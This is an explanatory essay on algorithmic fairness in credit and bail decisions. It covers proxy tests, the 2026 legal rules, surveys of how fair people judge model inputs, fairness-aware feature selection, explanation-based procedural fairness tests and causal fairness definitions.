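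The test is this strict because a record of who defaulted is a poor measure of how risky each person was. Most risky borrowers repay, so the residual keeps nearly all of an input's correlation with race. Bartlett and colleagues recognise that default is an imperfect measure of creditworthiness, and suggest also using estimates grounded in economic theory. Suppose the lender knew each borrower's chance of default given postcode and duration. In this town it takes four values (5%, 10%, 20% and 25%), and each belongs to just one combination of the two inputs. Borrowers with the same risk therefore have the same postcode and duration, so neither input can be correlated with race among them, and both pass. (A straight-line regression would miss this and leave a gap of about 20 points for postcode.) The verdict depends on how the target is measured, even though the arrows in the causal graph are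 the same in both versions of the test.

A biased target can also hide discrimination. Bartlett and colleagues cite an algorithm that used the cost of care to measure how ill patients were. Black patients had historically incurred lower costs than equally ill white patients, so an input could seem acceptable when compared with cost even if it would seem discriminatory when compared with illness. A large sample can cause a different problem by making an unbiased input fail the usual significance test over a trivial chance difference. This happened to Bartlett and colleagues' muscle measure when they simulated two million employees, so they recommend checking the size of any correlation as well.

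Testing inputs separately can also miss proxies. Commenting on a proposed federal housing rule, the Santa Fe Institute objected that a combination of inputs can act as a proxy even if no single one does. The test can also flag an input wrongly. Browser type has nothing to do with race in the invented town, but default is a collider, so the two are related among borrowers who defaulted. The test could therefore find a correlation with race that does not exist in the whole population.

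These are serious problems if the test is used as a pass-or-fail rule. The test is more useful for finding inputs that burden qualified people, but someone still has to decide whether the burden is justified.

### The rules in December 2026

In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to eliminate the use of disparate impact liability as far as possible and to give its enforcement low priority. An executive order cannot repeal Title VII, so workers can still sue for disparate impact under it. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Inclusive Communities* that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims also still stands, and that statute covers mortgages.

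Other loans depend on ECOA, whose text does not mention disparate impact by name. Lower courts had accepted the theory for decades, as Kumar and colleagues recount, but the Supreme Court never ruled on it. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B, which implements ECOA. The bureau removed the "effects test" and declared that ECOA does not recognise disparate impact liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) set July 21, 2026 as the effective date. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) that the bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Another firm, Greenberg Traurig, cautions in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that courts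 may not agree with the bureau's interpretation.

The riverside applicant is therefore unlikely to get federal help unless she has evidence of intent or wants a mortgage. States can still act under their own laws, as Massachusetts did when it reached its settlement with Earnest less than three months after the executive order.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further by requiring companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced it before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new statute, SB 26-189, drops that duty. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), it instead requires transparency, documentation and consumer rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions such as lending and hiring.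 It applies from January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it. Colorado's 2021 insurance law is closer to the Input Accountability Test. It targets outside consumer data that is correlated with race and harms a racial group more than the data's reasonable correlation with insurance losses would explain.

California's employment regulations have covered automated decision systems since October 2025. They define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one, which would include both postcode and loan duration in the invented town. Fagan's *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could settle how close is too close by developing caps on an input's proxy power as courts learn more. For car insurance, California uses a list of approved inputs.

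New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an annual bias audit comparing selection rates by race and sex, but it does not set a passing score or restrict inputs. New York State's insurance regulator warned life insurers in 2019 about using outside data with no demonstrable causal link to mortality. In broader guidance in 2024, the regulator asked for a statistically significant and rational relationship between an input and the risk, which is easier to show than causation.

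The EU AI Act places a few direct limits on inputs. Since February 2025 it has banned social scoring that leads to worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, and using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. For "high-risk" uses, including credit scoring, hiring and the pricing of life and health insurance, developers must examine their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay the Act's implementation. The Act does not list approved inputs for credit scores, so a European lender must still decide for itself whether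 a postcode is fair to use.

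## Can people's moral judgments decide which inputs are fair?

If the law doesn't list approved inputs, a lender could ask the public to help write a list. *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2016) proposed measuring the fairness of a decision process by surveying people about its inputs. In 2018 the same four researchers turned this into a method for choosing inputs. They reasoned that ordinary people have a moral sense of whether it is fair to use a fact about someone, and that this sense draws on knowledge of society that is missing from the data. They thought people were bad at guessing how an input would change the decisions, so they estimated that from the data.

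### Scoring a set of inputs

On their definition, the process fairness of a model is the share of respondents who consider every one of its inputs fair to use. If U is the set of all respondents and U_f is the set who consider input f fair, then for a set of inputs F

process fairness(F) = (number of people who belong to U_f for every f in F) ÷ (number of people in U).

They call this score feature-apriori fairness when respondents judge the inputs without knowing how each affects the decisions. Suppose five people judge three of the invented lender's inputs.

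| Respondent | Loan duration | Postcode | Browser type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Ben | Fair | Fair | Unfair |
| Chloe | Fair | Unfair | Fair |
| Dev | Fair | Unfair | Unfair |
| Eva | Unfair | Fair | Unfair |

A model that uses only loan duration scores 4/5, or 0.8. If the lender adds postcode, only Ana and Ben accept the whole set and the score drops to 0.4, even though most of the five accept each input on its own. Only Ana still accepts the set if the lender also adds browser type, so the score falls to 0.2. Adding an input can lower the score but never raise it, because anyone who objects to one input rejects every set that contains it. A model with no inputs gets a perfect score even though it is useless.

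The other two measures take account of an input's effects. When an input improves predictions, feature-accuracy fairness counts the people who would accept it if it did so. Suppose postcode improves predictions, Chloe and Dev would therefore accept it, and nobody changes their mind about duration. The score for duration and postcode together rises from 0.4 to 0.8. When an input makes outcomes less equal between groups, feature-disparity fairness counts the people who would still accept it. If postcode had this effect and Ben withdrew his approval, the score would fall from 0.4 to 0.2.

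In the 2018 version, an input counts as improving accuracy or increasing disparity if it does so by a set margin in a model with no other inputs. The 2016 version compared the full model with and without the input, which seems more sensible but means that adding an input can sometimes raise the score. For example, postcode might increase disparity by itself but not in a model that already has duration. Adding duration could then make postcode acceptable to people who had objected to it only because it increased disparity.

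### Searching for the best set

The lender now wants the most accurate model whose unfairness (1 minus the score) stays below some limit. A computer can try all 512 sets that nine inputs can form, but thirty inputs can form more than a billion.

A property called submodularity makes a shortcut possible. A quantity is submodular if each addition makes the same difference or less when the set is already larger. In the example, adding browser type to a model with no inputs raises unfairness by 0.6, because Ben, Dev and Eva object. Adding it to a model that has duration raises unfairness by 0.4, because Eva had already objected. If the model has both duration and postcode, the increase is only 0.2. Accuracy behaves in roughly the same way, because a new input often repeats what the model could already work out from the others.

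Grgić-Hlača and colleagues used algorithms that Rishabh Iyer and Jeff Bilmes published in 2013 for problems with this structure. The method gives each input a fixed unfairness score and adds inputs one at a time, favouring those that add the most accuracy relative to their score, until it reaches the limit. It then recalculates the scores for the set it has found and starts again. The mathematical guarantees do not strictly apply here, because accuracy is only approximately submodular. But where the researchers could check every possible set, the method's choice came very close to the best one.

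### Bail and stop-and-frisk

The researchers tried the method on two sets of American criminal justice records. They asked 200 US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to judge each input, and deliberately left the word "fair" undefined.

The news organisation ProPublica had collected records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom officials assessed in 2013 and 2014 with COMPAS, the program in the *Loomis* case. The records show who went on to reoffend, and they have since become a standard test for fairness methods, including causal ones. The 2016 survey of 100 respondents gives exact percentages for the nine inputs, six of which appear here.

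| Input | Fair to use | Fair if it makes predictions more accurate | Fair even if it makes Black people more likely to be rated high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Description of the charge | 86% | 92% | 71% |
| Number of juvenile felonies | 74% | 80% | 61% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Gender | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

A model with no inputs classified 55.6% of defendants in that study correctly. Using only the number of prior offences, which 95% of respondents accepted, raised this to 63.0%. The most accurate of the 512 models reached 68.1%, but it used age, sex and race as well as criminal history, and only 12% of respondents accepted all its inputs.

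The 2018 study shows what happens between these extremes. An unfairness limit of zero rules out every input, since somebody objects to each. As the limit rises, prior offences are allowed first, and accuracy jumps. Details of the charge and the number of juvenile felonies follow, with little further gain. At a limit of 0.55, the best set consists of prior offences and age, without those extra inputs, and accuracy jumps again. Age enters about where one would expect, given that 56% of the earlier respondents had not accepted it. The choice between a limit of 0.5 and one of 0.6 therefore determines whether the model uses age, and the survey gives no reason to prefer either.

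The other records came from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped people they suspected of crimes. The task was to predict whether someone stopped in 2011 had an illegal weapon. Because 97% of the stops had the same result, the researchers rebalanced the data so that the two results were equally common. Respondents judged 30 inputs, and the researchers examined all 65,536 possible sets of the 16 most informative. Respondents rated suspicion of a violent crime as fairer to use than "acting furtively", which they rated as fairer than race or sex. The loss of accuracy was even clearer than in the Florida data.

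Models with high process fairness also had fairer outcomes in both cases, because the inputs people approved of happened to carry little information about race. The researchers measured outcome fairness by taking the differences between white and non-white people in how often the model wrongly flagged them and how often it wrongly cleared them, then adding the two differences together. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues do not expect process fairness to bring fairer outcomes in general. It doesn't in the invented town, where refusing all long loans would turn away far more of group B's good borrowers than group A's, however many people thought duration a fair input. A model with unpopular inputs can also have fairly even error rates, as the most accurate model in the 2016 study did.

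### Why people object to an input

To learn why people judge some inputs fair and others unfair, Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked 576 Americans about ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire. In the main sample, 95% thought it fair to use a defendant's current charges in bail decisions, but only 26% accepted the criminal history of family and friends, and 21% accepted education and behaviour at school. Respondents opposed five of the ten inputs, either by a majority or on balance, though none of the five directly records a protected attribute such as race.

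Respondents also rated each input from 1 to 7 on eight properties. The table shows how a rating one point higher changed the odds that the respondent would call the input fair.

| Property of the input | Odds of "fair" multiplied by |
|---|---|
| It is relevant to the decision | 2.47 |
| It can cause the outcome | 1.29 |
| Someone can assess it reliably | 1.27 |
| The person can choose it | 1.18 |
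| It is private | 0.95 |
| Using it can cause a vicious cycle | 0.84 |
| Using it can harm a protected group | No significant effect |
| Membership of a protected group can cause it | No significant effect |

Friends' arrests are the clearest example of the vicious cycle. If courts treat people more harshly because their friends have records, more people will get records, and so more people will have friends with records.

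A single statistical model correctly predicted about 88% of the fairness judgments from these ratings. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues infer that people reason in much the same way from an input's properties to its fairness, and disagree mainly about which properties it has. They disagreed most about causes. On a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (unanimity), agreement about whether group membership causes an input stayed below 0.2. Asking the public therefore doesn't avoid arguments about causal graphs. The researchers suggest settling the causal facts with better data and then applying the reasoning that people share.

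This would work for some disputes. If two residents of the invented town disagree about postcode only because one doubts that floods lead to missed payments, flood and repayment records could settle the disagreement. But relevance has by far the strongest effect in the table, and the word is as ambiguous here as in administrative law. A respondent who calls school grades irrelevant to bail may mean that a court should not consider them. If so, her rating already contains the moral judgment it was supposed to explain.

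In *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, Albach (2021) asked 2,157 workers about inputs to one of six kinds of decision, including bail, loans, insurance and hospital care. In one version, she replaced the property "relevant" with the less ambiguous "increases accuracy". With some exceptions, that property alone predicted fairness judgments better than any combination of the other seven properties. A model trained on answers about one kind of decision predicted fairness judgments about another with about 80% accuracy.

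One reading of her result is that people mostly call an input fair when they think it improves predictions. Surveys would then collect guesses about something the lender can measure. But people who dislike an input may also be reluctant to admit that it is useful. Each person gave both answers, so the correlation cannot show which judgment influenced the other. In either case, people consider more than accuracy, because 58% of the 2016 respondents did not accept race even on the assumption that it improved predictions.

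### How firm are these judgments?

Surveys agree fairly well on how people rank inputs by fairness. The review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) found that people tend to rate inputs directly related to the decision as fairest and unrelated ones as least fair. The share of people who accept a given input varies much more.

Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing Perceptions of Fair Predictors for Machine Learning*, showed 90 workers graphs, mostly based on the Florida data, of how each of 11 inputs related to reoffending, and had them vote on whether to include each input. For age, 86.7% of the votes were in favour, compared with the 44% of people who had called it fair in 2016. The questions differed, so the comparison is loose, but the graphs clearly swayed some people. One participant wrote about race, "I really hate to include this one,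 but the chart doesn't lie". However, most participants voted against using height or left-handedness, even though the researchers showed them made-up graphs linking both to reoffending. In a later experiment with 80 people, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, found that the style of the graph significantly changed how fair an input seemed.

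Some participants in the 2019 study worked in groups of three, discussed the inputs they disagreed on, and then voted again. They changed their vote 48 times out of 222. Some changes look like learning, as when one participant pointed out that drunk driving can be a felony in one state and a misdemeanour in another, which made the others doubt that the degree of the charge was a fair input. Other changes look more like deference. In groups with a randomly appointed leader, women changed their vote 39.6% of the time and men 18.6%, a difference that did not appear in groups without a leader.

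A more basic problem is that people may object to an input because of the effects they assume it will have. Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021), in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, surveyed the general public, computer scientists and lawyers about assessing defendants before trial. Most opposed using race and gender, and often gave moral reasons that did not mention outcomes. Some participants then read two paragraphs saying that ignoring these attributes could put more Black and female defendants in jail. Support for using the attributes rose substantially, by similar amounts in all three populations.

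Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a model that ignores gender overestimates their risk. Nyarko and colleagues conclude that many people treat blindness to race and gender as a rule of thumb for protecting disadvantaged groups, rather than as a principle to keep whatever the consequences. But others do not, as in an earlier experiment they describe, *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning* by Harrison, Hanson and colleagues. Participants chose between imperfect bail models and generally preferred one that ignored race, even if it was less accurate for one group or gave that group bail less often. They were split when ignoring race led to unequal rates of false alarms.

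These findings also expose a flaw in the scoring. Under feature-apriori fairness, adding an input can never make a set of inputs more acceptable, but someone might reasonably think that race is unfair by itself and fair in combination with arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, a Black defendant's arrest record is weaker evidence of the risk of reoffending, and a model can correct for this only if race is one of its inputs. The German rule against credit scores based on address data alone similarly permits an address alongside other facts. A survey that asks about inputs one at a time cannot record judgments about such combinations.

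### Whose judgments count?

The 2016 survey asked whether an input was fair even if it made Black people more likely to be rated high risk. Three of its 100 respondents were Black. In 2018 Grgić-Hlača and colleagues wrote that they did not claim Mechanical Turk workers were the right people to ask, and that researchers could ask experts or any other group the same questions.

Fairness ratings depend partly on who gives them. In the 2018 study, very conservative workers rated inputs as fairer than very liberal ones did, and the liberals' ratings fell further when an input increased disparity. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2022) had 329 Americans rate eight of the Florida inputs on a seven-point scale. The average rating differed by about one point between the political extremes, but people of all political leanings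 ranked the inputs in nearly the same order. Changing the panel's political makeup would therefore barely change the ranking, but it could easily move an input across a fixed cutoff for fairness.

Respondents who had attended a bail hearing rated juvenile records as less fair to use than other respondents did, by 0.8 of a point for felonies and 0.7 for misdemeanours. The survey cannot show that the hearing changed their minds. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue that bodies overseeing algorithms should include people with direct experience of the decisions, as well as legal and technical experts. They leave open who should have the final say. Depending on the case, it might be policymakers, an oversight board or the general public.

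Even with a better panel, a majority could still override a minority. If a fifth of respondents live by the river and all of them object to postcode, their objections can lower its score by no more than 0.2. A lender with an unfairness limit of 0.5 could ignore them. A limit of zero would protect every minority, but it would give each respondent a veto and leave the lender with no model. More than half of the 2016 respondents accepted the use of gender if it improved accuracy, but that majority cannot settle whether a court should jail a man partly because he is a man. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, warn that the measures may carry human prejudice into the choice of inputs, and note that people's judgments change over time.

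The researchers mainly reply that they are describing how people judge, not proving that people judge correctly. In the 2018 follow-up, they write that the reasoning their respondents share is not "objectively true" and probably depends on their culture. That is a fair defence of the surveys as social science, but it gives up the claim that a high score makes an input just. Surveys are more convincing as a way to find objections. They revealed widespread unease about the use of school grades and friends' arrests, which discrimination law does not mention, and a court could investigate that unease without treating the survey results as binding. A lender that kept using postcode because 60% of respondents accepted it should still give the riverside applicant a reason that does not depend on the survey, which few of her neighbours answered.

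## What do automated selectors do without a causal model?

A lender that doesn't want to survey people can have software choose its model's inputs from the lender's own records. Automatic selection is already routine when fairness isn't a concern. Neutatz, Biessmann and Abedjan report in *Enforcing Constraints for Machine Learning Systems via Declarative Feature Selection* (2021) that 78% of 1.2 million model-building runs on OpenML, a platform for sharing experiments, included automatic feature selection. A model with fewer inputs trains faster and is less likely to fit chance patterns in old records.

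The simplest selectors rank inputs by how strongly each is related to the target and keep the top few. Forward selection starts with no inputs, tries adding each one, keeps whichever improves the model most, and repeats until no addition helps. Neither method takes race into account unless someone sets it up to. When Neutatz and colleagues ran 16 selectors on 19 datasets, rankings designed for accuracy failed to meet strict fairness requirements. Forward selection was better suited because it tries more combinations of inputs.

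### Putting a price on unfairness

In *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning* (2021), Belitz, Jiang and Bosch changed what forward selection tries to maximise. At each step, their method picks the input that gives the highest value of

accuracy − weight × unfairness.

The user chooses the unfairness weight. Accuracy is the model's AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

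Suppose the invented lender refuses the half of its applicants that the model rates as riskier, and measures unfairness as the gap between the two groups' approval rates. Half of each group use the browser that garbles the payment page, and 18% of those users default, compared with 12% of everyone else. The table shows the first selection step for four inputs.

| Input tried | AUC | Approval gap | Score with weight 0 | Score with weight 1 |
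|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan duration | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Postcode | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Surname initial | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 | −0.04 |
| Browser type | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

With a weight of 0, the method picks loan duration. With a weight of 1, it picks browser type and then stops, because any further input would widen the approval gap by more than it raised the AUC. Adding duration, for example, would raise the AUC from 0.56 to 0.69 but create a gap of 0.50. The lender is then left judging applicants by browser type, even though duration was the only input it had approved. The method stops picking duration first at any weight above about 0.2, and it gives no rule for how many points of AUC a point of approval gap is worth.

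Belitz and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 4 on one simulated and three public datasets, using six statistical definitions of unfairness and three kinds of model. Unfairness fell as the weight rose for most combinations of definition and model. In a small subset of the 72 combinations, unfairness was already low, and raising the weight changed neither unfairness nor accuracy. In the rest, accuracy fell too, but they describe the loss as acceptable and generally proportional to the gain in fairness. Whether a lender would accept that loss depends on how much each mistake costs.

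### Scoring the information in each input

Forward selection has to train a new model for every input it tries. Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues (2021), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, score inputs directly from the data. Their basic quantity is mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. For a set of inputs S and a target Y, they define

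accuracy(S) = I(Y; S | race, all other inputs)

discrimination(S) = SI(Y; S, race) × I(S; race) × I(S; race | Y).

The vertical bar means "once these are known". SI stands for shared information, the information about Y that S and race both provide. Discrimination is the product of three factors, so it is zero if any of them is zero. This happens when an input is unrelated to default, unrelated to race, or unrelated to race among people with the same repayment result. The last exemption resembles the Input Accountability Test, which also allows a disparity that comes entirely from the target.

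Inputs carry overlapping information, so the method averages each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could enter the model. This average is called a Shapley value, after a game theory method for dividing credit among team members. An input's final score is its accuracy value minus α times its discrimination value, where α is another weight the user chooses.

In the invented town, the surname initial has an accuracy value of zero, which is sensible because it adds no information about default once race and the other inputs are known. But loan duration, taken alone, has a discrimination coefficient about a quarter higher than postcode's, even though the two predict race equally well. Duration is the better predictor of default, so it shares more information about default with race, and the formula penalises it partly for predicting default well.

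Something similar happens with the Florida data. Khodadadian and colleagues scored five inputs for 5,334 Black and white defendants.

| Input | Accuracy value (× 100) | Discrimination value (× 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 3.61 | 5.05 |
| Length of stay | 1.83 | 2.31 |
| Age | 1.79 | 6.09 |
| Gender | 0.42 | 1.68 |
| Degree of the charge | 0.17 | 1.39 |

Age and prior offences are the strongest proxies for race, and removing either one reduced the difference between the model's predictions for the two groups more than removing any other input. Yet almost everyone in the 2016 survey accepted the use of prior offences. If a court dropped every input with a negative score, the degree of the charge would be removed first as α rose, at about 1,200. It has the lowest discrimination value, but it would go first because it predicts so little. Prior offences would remain until α reached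 about 7,200.

The method still relies on a causal assumption. Khodadadian and colleagues assume that the protected attribute affects the outcome only through the inputs. This holds in the invented town, but the scores would look just as precise if it didn't.

### Building new inputs

A lender that drops every suspect input may lose useful information. Salazar, Neutatz and Abedjan (2021), in *Automated Feature Engineering for Algorithmic Fairness*, try to recover some of it with a system called FairExp. The user first says which inputs are sensitive or inadmissible. FairExp then builds thousands of new inputs by adding, multiplying and averaging the old ones. It adds inputs, starting with the simplest, for as long as they improve accuracy, and afterwards removes those whose removal improves fairness. (A stricter version also runs a causal selector called SeqSel.)

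In one test, Salazar and colleagues used American census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Sex was the sensitive attribute, and marital status was inadmissible because the data gave household incomes for married people and included more married men than married women. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Their fairness score compares the odds of a favourable prediction for men and women with the same admissible characteristics. Both scores here are out of 100.

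| Inputs used | Accuracy | Fairness | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the original inputs | 68 | 22 | 9 seconds |
| Sex and marital status dropped | 61 | 87 | 9 seconds |
| Chosen by FairExp | 64 | 81 | 45 hours |

FairExp recovered about half of the lost accuracy but lost some fairness, and its fairness score varied widely between test runs. It did better on German credit records, where it scored higher than simply dropping the sensitive attribute did, in both accuracy (81 against 78) and fairness (100 against 83).

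The new inputs deserve some suspicion, because at least one of them can reveal a person's marital status. It measures how much local-government employment varies among people of the same marital status, so everyone with the same status gets the same number. The same problem would arise if the invented lender replaced postcode with "the share of long loans in the applicant's postcode". That share is 62.5% by the river and 37.5% on the hillside, so it would still identify the postcode.

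A flexible model may be able to decode such disguised inputs more fully than a simple one. In a separate comparison on the census data, fairness was 91 with logistic regression, a simple method that gives each input one weight, and 64 with gradient boosting, which is more flexible. Salazar and colleagues attribute the drop to the way gradient boosting selects among its inputs for accuracy, but it could also be due to gradient boosting decoding disguised inputs.

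### Comparing explanations

The selectors so far judge a model by its inputs or its results. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, try to measure what happens in between. Unlike the survey scores of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, their test needs no human judges. It has three steps:

1. Pick 50 people at random from each group and match each of them with the most similar person in the other group, giving 100 pairs.
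2. Calculate how much each input raised or lowered the prediction for each person. The usual tool is SHAP, a popular explanation technique that also uses Shapley values.
3. Test whether the explanations for the two groups differ by more than chance would produce. The result is a p-value between 0 and 1, and a model passes if it is above 0.05.

A neural network trained in the ordinary way on the Florida data, with race among its inputs, passed with an average of 0.62. Its predicted reoffending rates for Black defendants and others still differed by 24 percentage points. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model can use an unfair input and still have a fair process.

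That conclusion is hard to draw from a p-value, which measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, not its size. In the paper's own trials, the test detected deliberately unfair models more reliably as the number of pairs grew, so a pass may only mean that the sample was too small. Poor matches cause the opposite mistake by making a fair model look less fair. On a German dataset of only 1,000 people, a model built to be fair scored 0.525, whereas similar models scored above 0.94 on the other eight datasets.

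The test can also miss proxies. Suppose the invented lender leaves out race and uses only postcode. Every riverside applicant in group A has an exact match in group B, and the model treats both identically, with the same explanation. The lender therefore gets a perfect score however heavily it penalises riverside residents. On simulated data, Wang and colleagues' method flagged a proxy every time, but that proxy predicted group membership so well that there were few good matches.

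Wang and colleagues compared SHAP with two faster techniques, which measure how sensitive a prediction is to small changes in each input. The scores agreed almost perfectly, and the average running time fell from 85 seconds to about a quarter of a second. But the comparison used logistic regression, where all three techniques amount to little more than multiplying an input's weight by the person's distance from the average, so it provides little evidence about whether the choice of technique affects the results for neural networks.

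Deliberate deception is a more serious problem. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes experiments in which researchers built discriminatory models that produced innocent-looking SHAP explanations. The survey concludes that explanations calculated after training cannot certify that a process is fair, and that determining whether it is fair from observational data requires causal assumptions.

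### Training for similar explanations

In *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, the same four researchers turned their test into a training method. They penalise the model during training when its explanation for a person differs from its explanation for the closest match in the other group. SHAP would be too slow to use in training, so they train with a faster explanation technique and use SHAP only for the final test. Testing with a different technique gives some evidence that the improvement isn't an artefact of the one used in training.

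Across seven datasets, the average process score rose from 0.16 to 0.92, and accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.5%. The average gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions shrank from 19 percentage points to 12. In the Florida data, however, the gap widened from 24 points to 26, even though the process score rose to 0.98.

To find out where unequal outcomes come from, the researchers varied the data and the process separately. Models with high process scores, trained on data with group differences removed, had gaps of at most about 5 points. The researchers also assigned people to groups at random and trained models to treat the groups differently, which produced gaps of 21 to 47 points. When they made a simple model favour the group that the data disfavoured, the two biases cancelled out at first, but the gap grew again as the favouritism increased.

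They also tried three established methods that train a model to equalise its rates of positive predictions across groups. The gaps shrank, but the process scores stayed near zero, and on the Florida data and a set of law school records the scores fell from a pass to a fail. The models had begun to favour members of the disadvantaged group because of their membership, much like the manager's scheme for equal approval rates.

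### Is a penalty on unequal outcomes procedural?

These experiments suggest that a method can even out results without making the process fair. Belitz and colleagues still have a case for calling their selector procedural, because choosing inputs is part of making a decision and their penalty acts at that stage instead of adjusting finished predictions. As the penalty's weight rose, their method also chose sensitive attributes and unfair inputs less often.

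But the method selects inputs by the outcomes they produce. It has no rule against using browser type, and it would include race itself if using race narrowed the gap enough. The selector seems better described as a way to pursue outcome fairness by choosing inputs. That may be a worthwhile aim, though *Can Fairness Be Automated?* warns that treating fairness solely as an optimisation problem can have adverse side effects.

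A better formula wouldn't solve the underlying problem. Suppose worse flooding in the invented town raises the extra default risk of living by the river from 5 percentage points to 15, the same as for a long loan. Postcode and duration then have the same correlation with race (0.5), predict default equally well, and produce the same approval gap. Swapping their column headings wouldn't change the result of any calculation on the records. The lender approved duration because applicants choose it, but no column records that reason. FairExp could treat the two inputs differently only if a user had already declared postcode inadmissible.

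## How does a causal graph sort inputs into allowed and disallowed?

A causal graph cannot represent a lender's reason for approving loan duration as an input, but people can label its variables or routes as permitted or forbidden. They can then use a formula to work out which other inputs are allowed. Researchers have proposed several such formulas since 2017, the strictest of which permits no effect of race at all.

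### Ruling out every effect of race

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Write Ŷ for the prediction, and Ŷ(A) for the prediction a person would have received as a member of group A. For an applicant from group B with inputs x, the requirement is

P(Ŷ(A) = y | x, race = B) = P(Ŷ(B) = y | x, race = B)

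for every possible prediction y.

The test has three steps. For a group B borrower with a long loan, the first is to estimate from her record the background factors that the graph leaves out, such as how much she dislikes large instalments. The second is to change her race in the causal model's equations while holding those factors fixed, and the third is to recalculate everything that depends on race. Three quarters of group B take the long loan, compared with one quarter of group A. If moving from B to A never turns a short loan into a long one, only a third of group B's long-loan borrowers would still have taken a long loan as members of group A. A model that uses loan duration would give the other two thirds a different prediction, so it fails the test.

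The simplest way to pass is to use only inputs that do not descend from race. No chain of arrows leads from race to these inputs, so changing race in the equations cannot change them. In the lender's graph, duration, instalment, postcode and surname initial all descend from race. That leaves browser type, which is also what forward selection picked when the penalty on unequal approval rates was high.

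A model can use a descendant of race if the influence of race cancels out. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that looks only at colour overcharges them. Adding race as an input makes the model fair, because a linear model can then subtract the racial preference for red and recover the part of the colour choice that reflects aggression.

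Suppose race affects default because prejudiced employers turn people away. Default then descends from race, so even a lender that knew exactly who would default could not use that knowledge under this definition. This consequence is harder to accept, but Kusner and colleagues welcome it because the lender would otherwise pass on the employers' prejudice. The definition applies just as strictly, however, when race affects default through a choice that everyone is content to hold people responsible for. Most later definitions are attempts to allow for such choices.

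### Permitting routes through chosen variables

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, let the user label a variable as "resolving" if race influences it in a way the user accepts as non-discriminatory. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if any path of arrows leads from race to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable.

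If the lender labels duration as resolving, it can use duration and the instalment, because race reaches the instalment only through duration. It can also use browser type, which race does not reach. It cannot use postcode or surname initial.

Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Capuchin*, reach nearly the same verdicts with a formula about interventions. The user lists the admissible variables. Let K be any set of variables that includes all of them. A model is "justifiably fair" if

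P(Ŷ = y | do(race = A), do(K = k)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(race = B), do(K = k))

for every such K and every value k. In words, set the loan duration from outside, along with any other variables you like, and changing race must then make no difference to the predictions. If the user lists no admissible variables, the condition must hold for every set K, and Salimi and colleagues call it interventional fairness. They prove that a model is justifiably fair if every directed path from race to its prediction passes through an admissible variable. The reverse also holds, unless influences along different paths happen to cancel exactly.

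Their example of two university departments shows why the formula has to cover so many sets. One department admits only qualified men, and the other admits only qualified women. If both receive the same number of applicants, and sex has no bearing on qualifications or department choice, then changing everyone's sex does not change the overall admission rate. The discrimination appears only when we also set the department. The formula compares probabilities for whole groups, which makes it easier to check against data than counterfactual fairness. It also means that a process could pass while favouring men in half of all cases and women in the other half, for reasons nobody recorded.

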